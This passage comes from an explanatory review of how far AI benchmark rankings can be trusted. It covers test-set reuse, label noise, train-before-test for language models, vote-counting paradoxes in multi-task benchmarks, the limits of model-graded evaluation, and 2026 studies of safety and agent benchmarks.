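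Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar real models are. Averaged over all pairs of 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. The similarity reduces d, the share of images on which only one of the two models is right, from 0.38 to 0.15, which makes a comparison as precise as if the test set were 2.5 times as large.

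Similarity explains the precision of rankings better than it explains the lack of overfitting. For models fixed in advance, the usual calculation allows about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images before any score is likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Mania and colleagues raised that number about fourfold by accounting for similarity. For adaptive reuse, their improved bound requires every model a researcher might have built, had the scores been different, to be close to one of a fairly small set of reference models. Measuring the models that researchers did build can't establish this.

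ImageNet's 1,000 classes may also have helped, since worst-case overfitting is slower with more classes. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, starting from a model with about 75% accuracy. Their best attack used test scores to choose between the model's two most likely answers for each picture, and it inflated the score by about 3 points after 5,000 tests. A researcher who isn't trying to cheat would probably gain less. But the number of classes can't explain everything, because CIFAR-10 has only ten, and Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in 40 Kaggle competitions scored with a metric normally used for two-class problems.

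Hardt's book gives most weight to the community's norms and practices. One norm is that new methods must beat the best earlier result. Freiesleben and Zezulka, citing Hardt, call this the "iron rule". Researchers who respond only to new records use the test set much as they would if Blum and Hardt's leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder, hid all other scores.

A rough calculation suggests that paying attention only to records would remove much of the theoretical danger of overfitting. Suppose researchers tested 10,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images and reacted only when the record rose by another half point. The record could rise this way about 53 times between AlexNet's 56.5% and PNASNet's 82.9%. Counting the possible histories, as in the proof for the Ladder, limits the error to about 6 points. If every score had led to one of two decisions, the limit would be 26 points. But 6 points is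 still far more than the overfitting that Roelofs and colleagues found in most competitions.

The evidence that norms protected against overfitting is indirect. Recht and colleagues mention the Ladder as a possible explanation, alongside the limited variety of models that standard training produces, and say that their experiments give little reason to prefer either. Kaggle showed contestants the public scores of both their failed and successful attempts, yet overfitting remained small. Contestants may have ignored the failures, or something else may have limited overfitting. To find out, we would need records of what researchers tried after a disappointing score, which published papers seldom include.

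### Why noisy labels can leave a ranking intact

ImageNot's unchecked labels lowered every score without changing the order. A simple case with two classes shows how this can happen. Suppose each test label is wrong with probability r, regardless of the question or the model. A model with true accuracy a then gets a score of

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + (1 − 2r)a

As long as r is below one half, a more accurate model still gets a higher expected score. If 20% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 85% score about 74% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so detecting it takes more examples.

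Benchmark makers often pay several people to label each example and take a majority vote. Florian Dorner and Hardt proved in *Don't Label Twice* (2024) that, for comparing two classifiers on a two-class problem, it is better to spend the same number of labels on more examples with one label each. Suppose there is money for 30,000 labels, each wrong 20% of the time, and the two models give different answers on 10% of examples and differ by half a point in true accuracy:

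| Use of 30,000 labels | Wrong labels | Expected gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each on 30,000 examples | 20% | 0.30 points | 0.18 points | 1.6 |
| Majority of three on 10,000 examples | 10.4% | 0.40 points | 0.32 points | 1.3 |

Voting makes the labels more accurate and widens the expected gap, but losing two thirds of the examples outweighs that benefit. The advice assumes that additional unlabelled examples are cheap, which is true of web images but often not of medical scans.

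It also assumes that labelling errors don't favour either model. Some did on ImageNet, because the leading models that Beyer and colleagues studied had learned which of several correct labels the official key was likely to contain. Adding examples with the same bias would only make a wrong ranking look more certain.

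## Whether rankings can be trusted for language models

The ImageNet models whose ranking held up on new pictures had all learned from the same training set, but each language model developer gathers its own text, mostly from the web, and few disclose what it contains. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap without the data.

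A language model may rank first because it is better or because its training more closely resembled the test. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt asks whether the reader would prefer a worse student who prepared well for the exam or a better one who prepared less. Identifying the better student requires adjusting the results for preparation.

### Training on the test task

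Sometimes a model has seen the test questions themselves during training. Researchers call this leakage or contamination and regard it as an error. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes small models trained on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test. Their scores rose through superficial memorization.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a different problem. Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's task during training, without using its questions. MMLU, for example, consists of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a developer can prepare a model for it without cheating by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Qwen's developers included instructions and answers in their training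 text, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly by checking how it affected benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider all this legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

To measure the effect, they tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. They used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that take several steps. They split the models at November 2023, because developers began to report such practices around then, and compared older and newer models at equal computing power with the formula

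accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models' lead was within about half a point of zero on both benchmarks. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training. Accuracy still rose with computing power, so the fine-tuning had not simply made all models equal.

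Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only some of the older models, they led the rest by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning both groups removed this lead.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. Two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally show a model only the question and check which of four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the prompt instead listed all four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The reverse change to MMLU eliminated their lead on that benchmark. If they had memorized MMLU's answers, they should have kept some of that lead. Newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining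 knowledge.

Rankings can be seriously misleading when developers differ in how much they prepare their models for the test. On the raw scores, the Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 at every level of computing power, and an older family called Pythia did no better than guessing. After equal fine-tuning, all three families followed about the same curve of score against computing power. The differences in raw scores therefore mostly reflected which developer had prepared its models for the test.

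Newer models still improve on older ones in some ways. The comparison holds training computation fixed, and newer models often use it to train on more data instead of adding parameters, so they need less computing power to run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 roughly matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 after similar amounts of training computation. Someone who wants a model to solve word problems also benefits if its developer has already trained it to do so.

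### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and in time everyone did it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turn the same idea into a general procedure. They fine-tune each model on a benchmark's training data, then score it on the test set.

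They applied train-before-test to 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared the rankings from two benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

| Average agreement (Kendall's τ) | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
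|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Natural Questions Open against all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

If ties are ignored, the overall change means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Because the starting figure for mathematics was low, even a user who cared only about mathematics would have seen conflicting rankings.

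Fine-tuning could itself have created this agreement, for instance by favouring models that learn quickly from small datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed differences that already existed between the models. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, but instruction training itself makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

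The rankings may agree mainly because they place larger models above smaller ones. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after fine-tuning, a single factor that rose with training computation explained 86% of the variation in scores. Confirming that larger models beat much smaller ones is useful, but most buyers choose between models of similar size. Benchmarks still disagree on 12% of model pairs, which probably include many of those choices. However, size can't explain the rise in agreement from 0.52 to 0.76, because both comparisons used the same models.

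Train-before-test also measures something narrower than most leaderboards do, namely how well models perform after the same fine-tuning. Suppose model A scores 70% as released and model B 60%, but after the same fine-tuning A scores 75% and B 80%. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents should choose B, while someone who will use the model as released should choose A. Zhang and colleagues call performance after fine-tuning "potential" and recommend reporting it alongside ordinary scores. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, now ranks models by potential.

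The procedure requires training data and models that can be fine-tuned, and evaluators often lack one or the other. Many recent benchmarks come without training data, and some commercial developers make it hard to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developer is at fault when a model is hard to fine-tune. That may be true, but it doesn't help people who have to compare those models now.

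A lack of training data may be easier to overcome. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), Wang and Heckel point out that suitable data are hard to find and that results vary with the data chosen. They replace the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and their version needs no separate training set. Their method also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, closer together. This result independently supports the idea that unequal preparation causes some of the disagreement between benchmarks.

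Equal preparation might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If evaluators tune every model before testing, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

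### Combining many tasks into one ranking

ImageNet had one task, but people use language models for almost anything, so evaluators combine results on dozens of tasks into a multi-task benchmark. Zhang and Hardt compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates, in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). Some benchmarks average the scores. Others, such as HELM, use only the order of the models on each task and rank each model by how often it beats the others.

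Counting wins has a known flaw. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, and then a weak model C enters:

| | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, then B | B, then A | A 3, B 2 |
| With C | A, then B, then C | B, then C, then A | B 7, A 6, C 2 |

C loses to B on all five tasks and to A on three, so nobody would choose it. Yet adding C moves B ahead of A, although A and B perform as before. B beats C five times and A beats C only three times, and this difference of two outweighs A's head-to-head lead of one over B.

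A different way of counting would not remove the difficulty altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule for three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks. If the rule uses only the order on each task and must work for any combination of orders, it cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

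- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- A model that wins on every task ranks higher.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

The theorem does not apply to averaging scores, but averaging has a similar weakness. Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points on one task and trails by 4 on another, so A is ahead by 1 point on average. Replacing half of the first task's labels with random ones would cut A's lead on that task to 3 points, though A would still be the better model on it. B would then be ahead by half a point on average.

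Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes of this kind in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that count wins. The more the order of the models varied from task to task, the further a benchmark's overall ranking could shift. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a diverse benchmark run by the AI company Hugging Face, noisy labels could move one of the 100 models by about 85 places. Such changes hardly moved the ranking on ImageNet, which Zhang and Hardt had split into 20 artificial tasks.

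Hardt's essay goes beyond the evidence in describing this trade-off between diversity and stability as necessary. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect rule for combining rankings, but the link between diversity and instability is a correlation across 18 benchmarks, and it is weaker for benchmarks that count wins. The ranking shifts are also worst cases, which an ordinary new model would rarely cause. Still, Hardt accepts that the stability of the ImageNet era does not carry over to multi-task benchmarks. Train-before-test should help, because rankings can shift less when tasks agree more.

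Another response to ageing tests is a dynamic benchmark, which keeps adding examples that current models get wrong. But Shirali and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhang and Hardt, found that progress on such benchmarks can stall.

### When models grade models

Many tasks for language models have no answer key, and paying experts to grade long answers is expensive, so evaluators increasingly let one model grade another. This can distort a ranking even when the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers, and the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly. Model A answers those questions and a quarter of the rest correctly, so its true accuracy is 85%. Model B answers them and three quarters of the rest correctly, so its true accuracy is 95%. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95% and B only 85%, because B loses a point whenever it is right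 and the judge is wrong.

Statisticians can correct for such bias with a small number of human labels. The judge grades a very large set of answers, and people grade a small random sample of the same kind. If the judge gives a model 70% overall but scored the sample 6 points higher than people did, the corrected estimate is 64%. The estimate remains uncertain however many answers the judge grades, because the 6-point correction comes from a small sample.

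Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculate how much this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, where each verdict is simply right or wrong. Without further assumptions about the questions, no unbiased method can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two. A thousand human labels plus unlimited verdicts from the judge are then no more useful than two thousand human labels, so the judge saves at most half of the labels. It saves the least on new models that may be better than any available judge, which is where help is most needed.

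In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two and was often much lower, except when a strong judge graded a much weaker model. Dorner and colleagues also tried judges that gave probabilities instead of verdicts. This helped somewhat but did not raise the factor above the limit for the strongest models.

The limit depends on the judge being no better at judging than the model is at the task. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Judges can therefore be more useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialized grader. The result is discouraging for rankings at the frontier, because the leading models often differ by a few points and telling them apart takes many reliable labels.

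### Independent studies from 2026

Hardt's department produced most of the evidence so far. Three studies from 2026 come from other groups, but they aren't independent of one another because Sanmi Koyejo co-authored all three.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing rank models alike. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models scored too similarly and four because the rankings depended on how the prompts were worded. On tests of ability, such as knowledge and reasoning, the rankings agreed consistently. This supports Hardt's reliance on rankings more strongly than his own group's results for unadjusted models do, because Desai and colleagues did no fine-tuning. However, all the models had already received instruction training, which may have evened out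 some of the differences in preparation. The models also ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, so size may again explain much of the agreement.

Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning tests. A high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore a sign of general capability, not of special skill at reasoning. This fits the single factor that Zhang and colleagues found and supports the critics' complaint that benchmarks don't measure what they are named for.

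A ranking on one safety benchmark was often a poor guide to the ranking on another. The correlation between two tests for bias, or two tests for refusing harmful requests, was frequently near or below zero. Part of the reason may be that "bias" covers many different things. But BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests when scored by accuracy. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Whether benchmarks used a model as judge also predicted their agreement better than the concept they were meant to measure.

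Benchmarks that agree about models in general may still not separate the best ones. Koyejo reports that a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer distinguish between frontier models. Such a benchmark can still rank a weak model below a strong one, but the order at the top is mostly noise. This weakens Hardt's case where public interest in rankings is greatest. However, the finding is a reason to build harder tests, and it doesn't show that rankings fail on benchmarks where models still have room to improve.

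Targeted training is also a problem in speech recognition. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warn in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that models may score better because they have learned patterns peculiar to the public tests, not because they recognize speech better. In May 2026, Hugging Face added private recordings with various accents to its speech recognition leaderboard (*Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The main average still uses only the public tests, but visitors can include the private ones and see how the results change. If a model did well on the public recordings and fell several places on the private ones, targeted training would be a plausible explanation, but so would the different mix of accents.

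Rankings of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 31,000 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. It measured reliability as the share of the relevant variation in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than the particular test conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Agent leaderboards can therefore support firm conclusions about which system did best, but often not about which model is best.

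Adding tasks does little to solve this. If V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, W the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and s the number of scaffolds, then even infinitely many tasks cannot raise a benchmark's reliability for models above

V / (V + W/s)

With two scaffolds and equal variances, reliability can be at most 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Most of the benchmarks they studied in detail had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are rough.

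Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped much more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This is compatible with Zhang and Hardt's finding that diverse benchmarks are less stable, because the two studies measure different things. Hardy and colleagues treat benchmarks as samples from a larger collection and ask how well a model's average predicts its standing across that collection, so a broader sample gives a better estimate. Zhang and Hardt take a fixed set of tasks and look for the change that would disturb its ranking most. A broad leaderboard can be a good guide to which models are generally strong, even if the order of two close competitors depends on how the leaderboard's makers weight the tasks.
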